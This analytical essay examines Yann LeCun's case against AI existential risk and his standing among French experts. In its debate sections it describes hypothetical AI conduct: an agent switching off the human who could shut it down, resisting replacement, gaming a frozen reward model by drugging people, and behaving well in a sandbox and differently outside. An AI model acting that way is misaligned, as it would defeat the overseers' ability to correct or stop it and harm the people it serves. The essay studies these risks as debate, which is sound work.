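# Yann LeCun's Case Against AI Existential Risk and Its Influence on French Experts

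## Who Yann LeCun is in France, and how his influence can be judged

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist, born near Paris in 1960, and one of the inventors of deep learning, in which programs with many layers of adjustable parameters learn from examples. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. From 2013 until late 2025 he worked for Facebook (now Meta), where he founded the research laboratory Facebook AI Research (FAIR). He now chairs a company in Paris. He is among the most prominent scientists to argue that AI will not destroy humanity or escape its control, and many French researchers, officials and commentators have argued much the same. It is hard to say how much of that agreement he caused, since some of them may have thought so before he took up the subject and others had their own reasons.

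### Existential risk and the two texts of 2023

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI will cause human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over the future. In the second case, people survive but can no longer correct what machines do or take decisions back from them. Lost jobs, fake images, biased software and deadly accidents can be serious, but they fall outside the definition because a society can recover from them.

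LeCun's disagreement with those who fear such an outcome is narrower than it may sound. In a Wired interview excerpted in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Yann LeCun*, he had no doubt that machines would one day be more intelligent than people, and he thought people should feel excited about it. But he denies that such machines would try to take over. Separately, he denies that large language models (LLMs), systems that learn to predict the next piece of text and that underlie ChatGPT, will ever reach that level. A French expert can share his opinion of LLMs and have no opinion about extinction, or fear neither LLMs nor extinction and disagree with him on everything else. We therefore need to identify which view an expert holds before asking where it came from.

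Until 2023, mostly specialists discussed the question, but two short public texts changed that. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter whose signatories asked laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Bengio signed it, but LeCun and Hinton did not.

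On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, released the second text, a single sentence stating that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then a professor at Cambridge, had suggested that such a short statement could show agreement where a longer letter could not. More than a hundred professors of AI signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. This time both Hinton and Bengio signed. LeCun again did not, so the three 2018 Turing laureates were publicly divided.

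### A French training and an American career

LeCun earned an engineering diploma from ESIEE Paris, an electronics school, in 1983, and a doctorate from the Université Pierre-et-Marie-Curie, now part of Sorbonne Université, in 1987. In 1985, while still a student, he published an early form of backpropagation, in French, at a Paris conference. Backpropagation calculates how much each parameter in a network contributed to an error, and training uses this to decide which way to adjust each parameter. When ESIEE Paris (2024) made him its first honorary professor, its press office recalled that he had developed the first versions of the algorithm there.

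After a year with Hinton in Toronto, he joined Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, in 1988. There he developed convolutional networks, image-recognition systems with connections patterned on the visual cortex of mammals, and he and his colleagues used them to build a machine that read cheques. He recounts what followed in an essay accompanying the Collège de France's *Le « Deep learning », une révolution en Intelligence artificielle* (2016). Banks used the system widely from 1996, in France at Crédit Mutuel de Bretagne's cash machines, and by the end of the decade it read 10 to 20 per cent of all cheques in the United States. By his dating, researchers then lost interest in neural networks from about 1997 to 2012. In 2003, the year he became a professor at New York University, he, Hinton and Bengio started a programme to revive that interest, partly funded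 by the Canadian research foundation CIFAR. He likes to call it the deep learning conspiracy. Most researchers returned to neural networks almost overnight because of cheap graphics processors, better speech recognition and a wide-margin win by Hinton's Toronto group in the ImageNet image-recognition contest.

This history gives his opinions much of their weight. The Collège de France's press office wrote that he had devoted thirty years to deep learning despite initial scepticism. Having been right once against most of his colleagues, he is easy to believe when he tells them they are wrong about language models or extinction. But being right about how to train a network is poor evidence about whether a very capable one would stay under human control. Hinton and Bengio also worked through the years of scepticism and were proved right, yet they came to the opposite conclusion about risk.

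Facebook hired LeCun in December 2013 to create FAIR, and the laboratory opened a Paris site in 2015. The timing helped him in France, because within months he both headed a new industrial laboratory in the capital and held the Collège de France's annual chair in computing for 2015-16. The Collège is a public institution whose lectures are open to anyone, and it had set up the chair in 2009 with Inria, the national research institute for computing. LeCun gave his inaugural lecture on 4 February 2016 and followed it with eight Friday lectures. The first was "Why deep learning?" and the last, on 15 April, covered learning without labelled examples and opened a day of international talks. In a press file, Inria's staff reported that some of its teams were already working with the new Facebook laboratory on images, language, and the hardware and software that AI needs.

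The Association for Computing Machinery announced LeCun's Turing Award in March 2019. That autumn he published a French book for general readers, *Quand la machine apprend* ("When the machine learns"). On 31 December, President Emmanuel Macron signed a decree naming him a knight of the Legion of Honour. Some accounts date this decoration to 2020 and others to 2023 because the state gazette printed the list on 1 January 2020, but a new member takes rank only from the day of the ceremony (Journal officiel de la République française, *Décret du 31 décembre 2019 portant élévation aux dignités de grand’croix*, 2020). LeCun received the insignia from Macron in 2023.

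LeCun appears on that list under the economy ministry, as vice-president and chief AI scientist "d'un réseau social" ("of a social network"), with no mention of his professorship. The same gazette lists Laurence Devillers, a professor of AI at Sorbonne Université, under the research ministry. The economy ministry's list includes a second engineer from industry with a deflationary view of AI, Luc Julia, then an executive at an electronics company, who had published *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist") that year. The government was rewarding careers in technology, and it did so more than three years before the quarrel of 2023, so the decoration cannot have been a reward for LeCun's side in it. The same reasoning does not apply to the ceremony, which took place in the year of the two public texts, when he also joined the AI Commission, the body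 of experts that advised the government on AI in 2023-24.

On 19 November 2025, LeCun confirmed that he was leaving Meta. Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, was founded in Paris on 15 December, with LeCun as executive chairman and the French entrepreneur Alexandre LeBrun as chief executive. The company builds world models, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings change, which LeCun proposes as the way to go beyond LLMs. In March 2026 it announced a seed round (a start-up's first large investment from outsiders) of $1.03 billion, valuing it at $3.5 billion before the investment. The venture firm Cathay Innovation and Jeff Bezos's investment company were among the lead investors, and Nvidia and Samsung also took part. According to Crunchbase News, it was the largest seed round a European start-up had ever raised. The company also has offices in New York, Montreal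 and Singapore, and does not expect to have a product to sell for around five years.

LeCun has had a commercial interest in his opinions at every stage of the public dispute. Meta released open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and strict safety rules could have made that harder. AMI Labs needs investors who believe that LLMs will hit a limit. This does not make him insincere. He had set out his case against the fear of AI by early 2016, years before ChatGPT, and he told the Financial Times in 2025 that plenty of people at Meta would rather he did not call LLMs a dead end. But French officials who repeat his view are repeating the view of an interested party, and others with the same interest may also have influenced them.

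### How French institutions and newspapers introduce him

French institutions nearly always present LeCun first as a founder of his science. The Collège de France called him one of the "fathers" of deep learning and one of the most eminent researchers in AI. ESIEE Paris describes him as the second French winner of the Turing Award, after Joseph Sifakis in 2007, and as president of its scientific council. Université Côte d'Azur (2022) gave him an honorary doctorate during the week of an AI trade festival in Cannes. *Yann LECUN*, from the yearly gathering of economists and business leaders Les Rencontres Économiques, lists his Sorbonne doctorate, his Turing Award and his seat in the French Académie des sciences beneath his title at Meta. His employer also put him first. Facebook's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* names the company's chief AI scientist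 before his two fellow laureates in both the headline and the text.

*Yann LeCun*, a short biography from the Collège de France, still lists him as a visiting professor and Meta's chief AI scientist, though he no longer holds either position.

Hardly any of these introductions mention AI safety. They endorse his work on neural networks, and the authority this gives him carries over to whatever subject an interviewer raises. The trade press is more guarded. ActuIA's *Yann LeCun*, an undated profile on a French news site about AI, calls him "an influential and often polarizing figure" and attributes this to his defence of open models and his opposition to regulation that might hold back innovation. It adds that these positions set him apart from Hinton and Bengio.

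French publications quote LeCun even in articles about other subjects. In February 2021 ActuIA opened its announcement of a forecasting competition run by Hypermind, a prediction company, with a maxim its writers said LeCun often repeats, "Prediction is the essence of intelligence". The general press has treated him as a personality since at least September 2015, when Libération profiled him under the headline "Yann LeCun, le temps des machines" ("the age of machines"), a few months before his lectures at the Collège. When AMI Labs announced its funding on 10 March 2026, Le Figaro reported in its headline that LeCun was raising a billion dollars for "his" start-up, and the business site Maddyness reported in its headline that he was launching the company. Neither headline named LeBrun, who runs it.

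These examples show that French editors expect their readers to know LeCun's name, but not how often journalists ask him, rather than someone else, about existential risk. Counting his mentions in the press would not show this either, because most articles that mention him concern Meta's products, a prize or fundraising. A more useful measure would be the share of French articles on existential risk that quote him, compared with the shares that quote Bengio and researchers who work in France.

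Bengio is the natural comparison because he shares nearly all of LeCun's advantages. He was born in France and speaks French. He received the same decoration from France's ambassador to Canada in Montreal on 7 March 2022, according to his institute's *Professor Yoshua Bengio appointed Knight of the Legion of Honour by France* (Mila, 2022). Three months later ActuIA reported his entry in the Larousse dictionary. Sifakis, the first French winner of the Turing Award, is a harder case for anyone who thinks that French experts simply follow their most decorated colleague, because he signed the extinction statement of May 2023. Both sides of the debate therefore had prestigious experts with French citizenship and fluent French. LeCun also had a presence in Paris, which Bengio lacked, through a laboratory that hired there, joint projects with Inria, theses he supervised with ESIEE, and his role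 as scientific adviser to Kyutai, a Paris research laboratory that the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel and others have funded since 2023. If he shaped French opinion more than Bengio did, those ties are the most likely reason.

### Four tests for influence

Even if a French expert knows of LeCun and agrees with him, that doesn't prove he influenced them. For example, a French professor might say in 2024 that talk of extinction is science fiction that suits the big American companies. LeCun says much the same, and the professor has surely heard of him.

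But the professor may have got the idea elsewhere. Within weeks of the May 2023 statement, critics who owed nothing to LeCun's arguments had made similar points. Human Rights Watch argued that scientists should attend to the known harms of AI instead of speculative ones. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the social harms of AI, objected that the people warning about rogue machines were the same ones who had invested billions in the companies building them. American journalists raised the suspicion of regulatory capture, in which large firms shape rules to shut out competitors. Gebru and LeCun would agree on little else, so a French sociologist who dismisses existential risk in 2024 could easily be a reader of Gebru who is hostile to LeCun's work.

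People may also hold an opinion first and then turn to LeCun because he shares it. A minister who wants a national AI industry has good reason to appoint a famous scientist who thinks the dangers are overblown, and an editor tired of apocalyptic headlines has good reason to call him. LeCun may even owe part of his own view to France, since he learned the subject in Paris in the early 1980s among engineers who may have been skeptical themselves. Agreement with LeCun fits all of these explanations equally well, so telling them apart requires evidence that would differ depending on which is true. The answers to four questions provide most of that evidence.

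The first test is *timing*. If a view was held in France before LeCun campaigned for it, he cannot have started it there, though he may have strengthened it. The campaign is hard to date. The dispute became public in 2023, but his 2016 essay for the Collège de France already contains the main lines of his case. He wrote there that a Terminator scenario is "immensément improbable", "despite the declarations of certain personalities", and that AI will not eliminate humanity on its own initiative. Opinions that French authors published before 2016 are therefore the best evidence of an independent tradition. The test is inconclusive for opinions published between 2016 and early 2023, because LeCun already had a French platform. After that, it can help only with people who changed their minds, and a change soon after an encounter with LeCun would be substantial evidence of his influence.

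*Contact* means that the people who hold the view worked with him, studied under him or cite him. Almost everyone in French AI would pass a loose version of this test, since Inria sponsored his chair and shared projects with his laboratory, and he presides over one school's scientific council and has honorary titles from others. The contact therefore has to be specific, such as a job at FAIR, a joint paper, a thesis, a seat on the same commission or, best of all, a text on risk that refers to him. It also has to be weighed against the people it did not influence. If researchers who spent years in his laboratory left worried about extinction, then working near him was not enough to determine a researcher's view, and those who left unworried may already have been unworried when they arrived.

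Wording can be evidence of influence when a speaker repeats LeCun's particular arguments or phrases. Common phrases are almost no evidence. People who mock the fear of AI routinely mention the Terminator, and LeCun did not invent the comparison. More unusual expressions are better evidence. In the 2016 essay he wrote that machines were still far from the intelligence of a rat. He compared intelligence to a chocolate cake, in which learning without labels is the sponge, learning from labelled examples the icing and learning from rewards the cherry on top. He argued that machines would have violent or jealous instincts only if their designers built them in explicitly, since humans got theirs from evolution. A French speaker who brings up the rat, or makes that last argument in the same order, has probably read or heard LeCun, directly or at second hand. The absence of such echoes weakens the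 case for influence but does not rule it out, because people often absorb a conclusion and put it in their own words.

The last test is whether industrial interest, national policy or disciplinary habit would explain the view without him. A French company that publishes open models would oppose heavy obligations on model makers even without LeCun. A government that fears dependence on American technology will prefer experts who see more danger in falling behind than in going too fast. Researchers in older branches of computing have seen several waves of promises about thinking machines fail, and are doubtful by habit. Some of these causes can be checked by comparison. If companies with the same interests take the same position in countries where LeCun has little standing, those interests explain the position better than his influence does. If French experts without such interests hold the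 view and argue for it in his terms, his influence becomes the better explanation.

The Collège de France's 2016 press release is a small test case for LeCun's influence. It stated, in the institution's own voice, that LeCun remained cautious about the "fantasmes" surrounding AI, a word that already classes the fears as fantasies. He was the Collège's guest, so contact is certain, and the release is early enough that it may have helped to spread the attitude. The wording proves little, since "fantasme" is an everyday French word for a fear one does not share. Press officers also present a guest's opinions sympathetically whatever they are, which is almost enough to explain it. The release is therefore good evidence that his view reached a French public in 2016 through a prestigious institution, but no evidence of what the Collège's professors thought.

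The four tests will sometimes conflict. Timing and rival causes limit how much LeCun can have contributed, while contact and wording show whether he contributed anything. Someone who had worked with him, used his arguments and also stood to gain from the conclusion may have taken from him only the words for a position they would have reached anyway. That is still influence, but a weaker form than changing someone's mind.

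## LeCun's arguments against existential risk, and the replies

LeCun makes four claims against existential risk, any one of which could be true even if the others were false. He holds that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, that LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence, that engineers can build safety into the systems that eventually reach it, and that warnings of extinction help large firms shut out open models.

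LeCun's most widely circulated statements on existential risk contain no argument. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) contrasted a survey of chief executives with LeCun's claim that an existential threat was "preposterously ridiculous", and Fortune put both in its headline. In October 2024, a Wall Street Journal columnist asked him whether people should fear that AI would soon be powerful enough to endanger them, and he answered that this was "complete B.S." He gives his reasons in his essays, his slides and a long quarrel on Facebook.

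### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

In September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. The essay disputes the film's premise that a sufficiently intelligent computer would do whatever it must to survive. LeCun and Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with a desire to rule because intelligence helped our primate ancestors win social rank and reproduce. In their view, intelligence is only the ability to use knowledge and skill in pursuit of a goal. It does not supply the goal, and it no more produces a drive to dominate than horns do. They add that natural selection gave every organism a survival instinct, but AI systems did not evolve this way.

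Zador and LeCun use animals to argue that dominance seems to go with testosterone more than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants are among the most intelligent animals and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans are clever and mostly solitary. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

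This expands on what LeCun wrote for the Collège de France in 2016, that machines would have violent instincts only if somebody built them in. It is a good answer to the film, but the people who worry most about AI had stopped assuming years earlier that machines would be ambitious. They argue from *instrumental convergence*, the claim that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay running, gather resources and prevent changes to the goal, because all of these help achieve it.

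When LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, a commenter named Elliot Olds told him that he had never addressed this objection. Several well-known researchers joined in, and a reader preserved the thread as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, stated the objection mathematically as a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent chooses a series of actions and each action changes its situation with known probabilities. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human in the model has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human.

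If the coffee is worth 1 and the human has a one in a thousand chance of switching the agent off first, leaving the human alone is worth 0.999 on average and pressing the button is worth 1. The calculation includes no value for survival, power or hatred, yet the best policy includes pressing the button whenever the chance of being switched off is above zero.

LeCun gave five replies. The first was that the robot no longer has a reason to stay on once the coffee has arrived. This applies to fetching coffee but not to Olds's example of a system told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, a goal that is never finished. LeCun then said that a designer would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and rather incompetent to leave out a way of adding new safeguards later. His last two replies were fallbacks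 in case the safeguards failed. He said that any machine is physically vulnerable, just as a virus with negligible intelligence can kill a person. He also said that a second machine built only to neutralise the rogue one would always win, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The virus example is hard to reconcile with the argument about the second machine. If something very simple can kill something very capable, having the more capable machine on one's side does not guarantee safety.

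Zador argued instead that killing people is rarely a robot's best plan because it risks retaliation. He added that a robot strong enough to ignore retaliation could protect itself in gentler ways, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

LeCun and Russell did not really disagree about the logic. LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people are clever enough to build super-intelligent machines and foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He added that cars without brakes would kill people too, but nobody leaves out the brakes.

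Russell answered that engineers leave them out all the time, because the usual method in AI is to fix an objective in advance and optimise it. His example was social media, where companies had told their software to maximise clicks. LeCun defended his employer, saying that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people. LeCun thought this was unremarkable, since everything society does has side effects, which people then correct.

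LeCun accepted that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, and that objectives must therefore be open to revision. But he saw little risk of accidentally building a system with a bad objective that nobody could change and enough power to threaten humanity. This risk worried Bengio, who was informally moderating the debate. He wrote that a badly chosen objective does only local harm while agents are weak, but that as they grow more powerful, the harm grows and the time left to react shrinks. He also suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability of solving the problem, while Russell might not be when everyone's life is at stake. If Bengio was right, the two sides could have agreed on every fact and still wanted different policies.

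Russell's model is limited because it describes the best possible policy in a world where the button exists and can be pressed without penalty, while real systems are imperfect optimisers in messier worlds. But it does refute the essay's inference, since a system that nobody gave a drive to dominate may still seek control. On LeCun's own account, we are protected by our ability to notice a bad objective and change it, and that ability does not depend on evolutionary history.

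*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, a later assessment on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, credited both sides of the exchange with some good points but doubted that anyone had significantly changed their mind. LeCun kept using the simpler answer. His slides for *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), presented at MIT in July 2023, answered the question of whether robots would take over by calling the idea "a projection of human nature on machines". Readers in France had access to both sides, since the French blog Parlons Futur reprinted the Facebook thread and explained in French what a Markov decision process is.

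### Whether LLMs will stop short of human intelligence

The MIT slides also contain LeCun's best-known argument about language models. An LLM produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and each new token depends on those already written. Engineers call such a model autoregressive. LeCun pictures every possible text as a path through a branching tree, in which the correct answers occupy one small part. At each token there is some probability *e* that the model steps out of that part, and on his picture it never returns. An answer of *n* tokens therefore stays correct with probability

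(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of error per token, a 100-token answer is correct about 37 per cent of the time, and a 1,000-token answer, roughly a page and a half of English, about 0.004 per cent of the time. To get the longer answer right half the time, the model would need an error rate below 0.07 per cent. LeCun concludes that autoregressive models are "doomed" and that nobody can fix the problem without a major redesign.

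Critics usually object that the errors are not independent, but this matters less than it may seem. If *e* is the chance of an error at a given token when all earlier tokens were correct, the probability of a fully correct answer is exactly the product of 1 − *e* across the tokens, whether or not the errors are related. The formula fails if *e* varies from token to token, or if the model can correct an error after making it.

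Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the error rate *e* varies enormously from token to token. Grammar and the preceding text nearly determine most tokens. A minority, around 9 per cent in the study they mainly rely on, depend on distant context or on knowledge, and errors in these tokens can make an answer wrong. If 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each carry a 1 per cent risk of error and the rest carry almost none, the answer is correct about 40 per cent of the time.

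That is far better than 0.004 per cent, but the decay is still exponential, and at 10,000 tokens the same calculation gives about 0.01 per cent. To avoid exponential decay, Arbuzov and colleagues need the number of important tokens to grow more slowly than the text, or to stop growing. They hypothesise that this happens, because even a book-length argument involves a limited number of critical decisions. They call their framework "a synthesis, not a derivation", and concede that nobody has measured all its quantities on a single benchmark.

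The evidence on whether models can correct their errors is also mixed. Models often revise an earlier step in the middle of an answer, which LeCun's tree does not allow. Running a model several times and taking the majority answer also corrects many errors. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points from this method on a standard set of school mathematics problems, without retraining. Voting helps when the runs make different mistakes, but not when the model lacks a fact, because then every run fails in the same way.

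Models are also poor at catching their own mistakes unaided. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and fixing it, and describes growing evidence that self-correction without outside feedback is fundamentally limited. It hypothesizes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to correct. A programmer's tests or a calculator supply this feedback, so correction should work best in fields like software, where the computer reports failures.

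The best measurements also come from software. METR, an American research organisation, gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have already been timed on. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the agent succeeds half the time. Since LeCun's formula is a claim about length, this is the nearest thing to a test of it.

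The first results seemed to support LeCun. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that METR's data fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute of human working time, which is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Under this formula, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25 per cent chance of finishing a two-day task. The best model in the data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50 per cent success rate on tasks that take humans 59 minutes. A constant failure rate predicts 80 per cent success on tasks of about 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15, a difference within the noise. Ord inferred that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

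But in Ord's account each model has its own failure rate, and better models have lower ones. A horizon of 59 minutes corresponds to a failure rate of about 1.2 per cent a minute, which gives an eight-hour task less than half a per cent chance of success. METR found that horizons were doubling about every seven months, so the failure rate was halving at the same pace. In May 2026, METR estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks cannot measure reliably beyond that. By Ord's arithmetic, a 16-hour horizon corresponds to a failure rate of 0.07 per cent a minute and a 71 per cent chance of success on the eight-hour task. The chance of success may therefore fall exponentially with task length without setting a ceiling on what models can do, because *e* keeps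 falling.

It has become harder to say whether the failure rate is really constant. Ord himself changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that it declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that METR's curves cannot show this. If half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes for some agent, the other half have one of 1,000 minutes, and the failure rate never changes within any task, overall success is about 75 per cent at 10 minutes, 47 per cent at 100 and 44 per cent at 200. The curve flattens as though the agent were becoming more reliable, but only because almost all the remaining successes are on the easier tasks.

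Zhao addresses this by comparing repeated runs of the same task. Two runs will tend to succeed or fail together if tasks differ greatly in difficulty, and will disagree more often if failure is mostly bad luck during the run. For the five frontier models in METR's older data, the runs agreed so often that the failure rate appears to rise during a task, under assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. That would make success on long tasks less likely than LeCun's formula implies. In METR's newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times, and human time may also be a loose measure of difficulty.

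METR's method has other weak points. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found a statistical model that predicts success better than METR's. Ord noted that every task in the original suite could be scored automatically, that none involved dealing with other agents, and that limits on resources were lax, which is rarely the case in ordinary work.

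Even so, these caveats concern the length of the horizons and the shape of the curve, and they do not revive the claim that autoregressive models must collapse over long outputs. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and the increase from there to many hours does not depend on the choice of curve. LeCun could reply that agents which reason at length and use tools already amount to the major redesign he asked for. That would keep his formula defensible, but it would lose most of its force as a prediction.

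LeCun's broader argument is that systems trained on text lack the knowledge of the physical world that lets a 17-year-old learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice and a ten-year-old learn to fill the dishwasher in minutes. METR's tasks don't test for this knowledge. An LLM could keep getting better at software and never match a person at physical tasks like these.

It is unclear, though, how much this matters for existential risk. If LLMs do stall, the same question applies to whatever replaces them. LeCun has published a design for a replacement, and it is much closer than an LLM to the kind of machine in Russell's example.

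### Objectives and guardrails

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper on machines that reason and plan, describes an agent made of several cooperating modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, and a world model predicts the states that would follow. A cost module then gives each predicted state a number that LeCun calls energy, or discomfort. The actor revises the sequence until its total energy is as low as the actor can make it, carries out the first action or two, and starts again. Control engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control, for decades, but in LeCun's design the machine learns the world model and part of the cost.

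The cost has two parts:

C(*s*) = IC(*s*) + TC(*s*),

where *s* is a state of the world. IC, the intrinsic cost, contains the agent's basic drives, and designers write it in by hand. LeCun's examples for a robot include pain, hunger, curiosity, and pleasure in human company and praise. TC, the trainable cost or critic, learns from experience to predict what the intrinsic cost will be later on, so that the agent need not simulate everything to the end. To prevent a drift towards bad behaviour, LeCun writes, the intrinsic cost must be immutable, closed both to learning and to outside modification. The company's own summary, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, adds that it would register violations of hard-coded constraints on behaviour.

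In the 2023 slides these constraints have become "guardrail objectives", which the system applies to every step of a plan and at every level of planning. An LLM learns by imitating text, and its developers then adjust it with human feedback. LeCun's system would instead search for a course of action, and would have to take the guardrails into account when choosing one. He says this makes such systems steerable and safe. He expects mistakes along the way and compares them to those of other technologies, such as early jetliners that lost wings and early cars that had no seat belts.

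His proposal has engineering merit because a constraint that applies at the moment of decision is easier to inspect than a tendency spread over billions of parameters. But minimising a cost guarantees only that the *predicted* cost is low. Safety also requires a guardrail that measures what its designers meant and a world model that correctly predicts what the action will do. The guarantee therefore depends on solving three problems that LeCun lists as unsolved in the same slides: learning the cost modules, planning with inaccurate world models, and preventing bad plans in parts of the world the system knows little about.

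Steve Byrnes, who works full-time on this problem, wrote the most detailed reply, *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He begins with the drives that LeCun lists, and makes the same argument about them as Russell does about the coffee robot. A robot that minimises hunger, in the form of a low battery, will favour plans that secure its power supply against people who might decline to recharge it. Pain and curiosity give similar results. Byrnes argues that removing the three drives would not help much, because curiosity may be necessary for the system to learn at all, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell raise the same difficulty.

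Byrnes then tries to build one of the kindly drives, which LeCun covers in a few phrases. In his example, engineers collect video from the robot's cameras and pay people to score each frame for whether nearby humans seem happy, are praising the robot or are in pain. The engineers train a network on the scores and freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. The robot could then plan to strap people to beds and keep them on a heroin drip, so that they thank it deliriously and without end, and the frozen network would probably score this plan as close to perfect. Byrnes uses the plan as an illustration rather than a prediction. He argues that a planner searches a vast range of actions for whatever scores best, and will therefore tend to find actions that score well but are not what the engineers intended. The critic has the same weakness, because it must judge situations unlike any it was trained on.

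Byrnes admits he is guessing at what LeCun had in mind, and a better drive may exist. Most people have something like it, so it is possible in principle. But Byrnes shows that nobody yet knows how to specify such a drive, and that making a drive immutable would not correct mistakes in it.

LeCun's 2019 and 2022 positions are in tension. In 2019 he argued against Russell that objectives must be easy to change when problems surface, and that machines would be easier to control than people because we can physically modify their firmware. In the 2022 paper, nobody may modify the intrinsic cost. The trainable part of the cost does not resolve the tension, because it learns to predict the intrinsic cost and so inherits its errors. The intrinsic cost is also not entirely fixed. It is a weighted sum of separate drives, and another module, the configurator, sets the weights to suit the task, so a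 guardrail could remain unchanged but have very little effect.

LeCun may mean that the system is not allowed to change its own drives, but its makers can replace them between versions. That arrangement is sensible, but it requires that the system not interfere with being replaced, which instrumental convergence puts in doubt.

LeCun says engineers will get the objectives right by "trial and error", with testing in sandboxed (isolated) systems. He adds that humanity has long designed objectives for entities more powerful than any individual, such as companies and governments, and calls this law-making. Russell countered in 2019 that fossil-fuel companies had foreseen global warming decades earlier and campaigned successfully against the remedies, so law-making had failed to correct a badly specified objective in time. LeCun agreed that designing objectives for governments and companies occasionally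 fails, and thought those failures were a more immediate existential threat than AI.

Trial and error worked for aircraft because engineers were still there after each crash to fix the design. An existential catastrophe, by definition, leaves nobody able to correct the mistake, so the comparison holds only if serious errors show up early, in weak systems. LeCun expects that they will. He says cat-level and dog-level AI will come before human-level AI, which would give engineers years of harmless failures to learn from. This is the best part of his case for safety by design, and it could well be right. It would fail if progress were abrupt, or if a system behaved well in the sandbox and differently outside it.

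### Regulatory capture and open models

LeCun's last claim, the fourth, concerns the people who give the warnings. At the end of October 2023 he wrote on X that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were lobbying for regulatory capture, and that scientists such as Bengio and Hinton were giving them ammunition. The suspicion is reasonable, because all three executives had signed the extinction statement that May, and costly safety rules would burden their companies less than they would a small competitor or a university.

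The fact that some people benefit from warning about AI does not tell us whether their warnings are true. A locksmith benefits from warning about burglars, but burglars do exist. Interests matter when we are asked to take someone's word for a claim, and much less when we can examine the argument, as we can with Russell's coffee robot. If interests were decisive, they would also count against LeCun, whose employer has a stake in open models. They would count least against the signatories of the May statement who had no company to protect, including most of the professors.

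LeCun's better argument for open models does not depend on anyone's motives. He expects people to rely on AI assistants for nearly everything in their daily lives. If a few companies controlled the underlying models, they would control what everyone reads and is told, which he calls "too dangerous". Bengio took a similar position in the 2019 exchange, saying that society should avoid giving too much power to any single person, company or AI.

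LeCun and Bengio disagree about what happens when anyone can download a powerful model. Bengio had asked how one could guarantee that nobody would release something dangerous out of stupidity or greed. LeCun answers in his slides that the bad people's AI "will be inferior to the Good Guys' AI police". This may be true of spam and disinformation, where defenders can run the same tools at a larger scale. It is less obviously true of attacks that cannot be undone once they succeed, and LeCun gives no reason to think the defenders' AI would stop them in time.

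Open release also weakens the case for safety by design. If people can physically modify a machine's firmware, as LeCun said in 2019, then anyone with a copy of an open model can remove its supposedly immutable guardrails. He could defend openness by relying on the AI police, or defend the guardrails by restricting who may have the model, but it is hard to see how he could get the full benefit of both openness and the guardrails.

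### The Munk Debate

LeCun argued his case before a paying audience on 22 June 2023 at one of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the public votes before and after each debate. Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, defended the resolution that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, opposed it. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a post on a forum popular with people who worry about AI, 67 per cent of the audience supported the resolution at the start and 33 per cent opposed it.

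Under the rules, the side that gains votes wins, and LeCun and Mitchell gained a few. The organisers, Munk Debates (2023), reported that only 3 per cent of the audience changed their opinions, while the blog Global Nerdy put the gain at 4 per cent. Either way, the audience still backed the resolution by nearly two to one. A commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* pointed out that 92 per cent had said beforehand that they might change their minds, and that the voting system failed at the end, so some people may not have cast a second vote. The shift was small enough that it could be noise.

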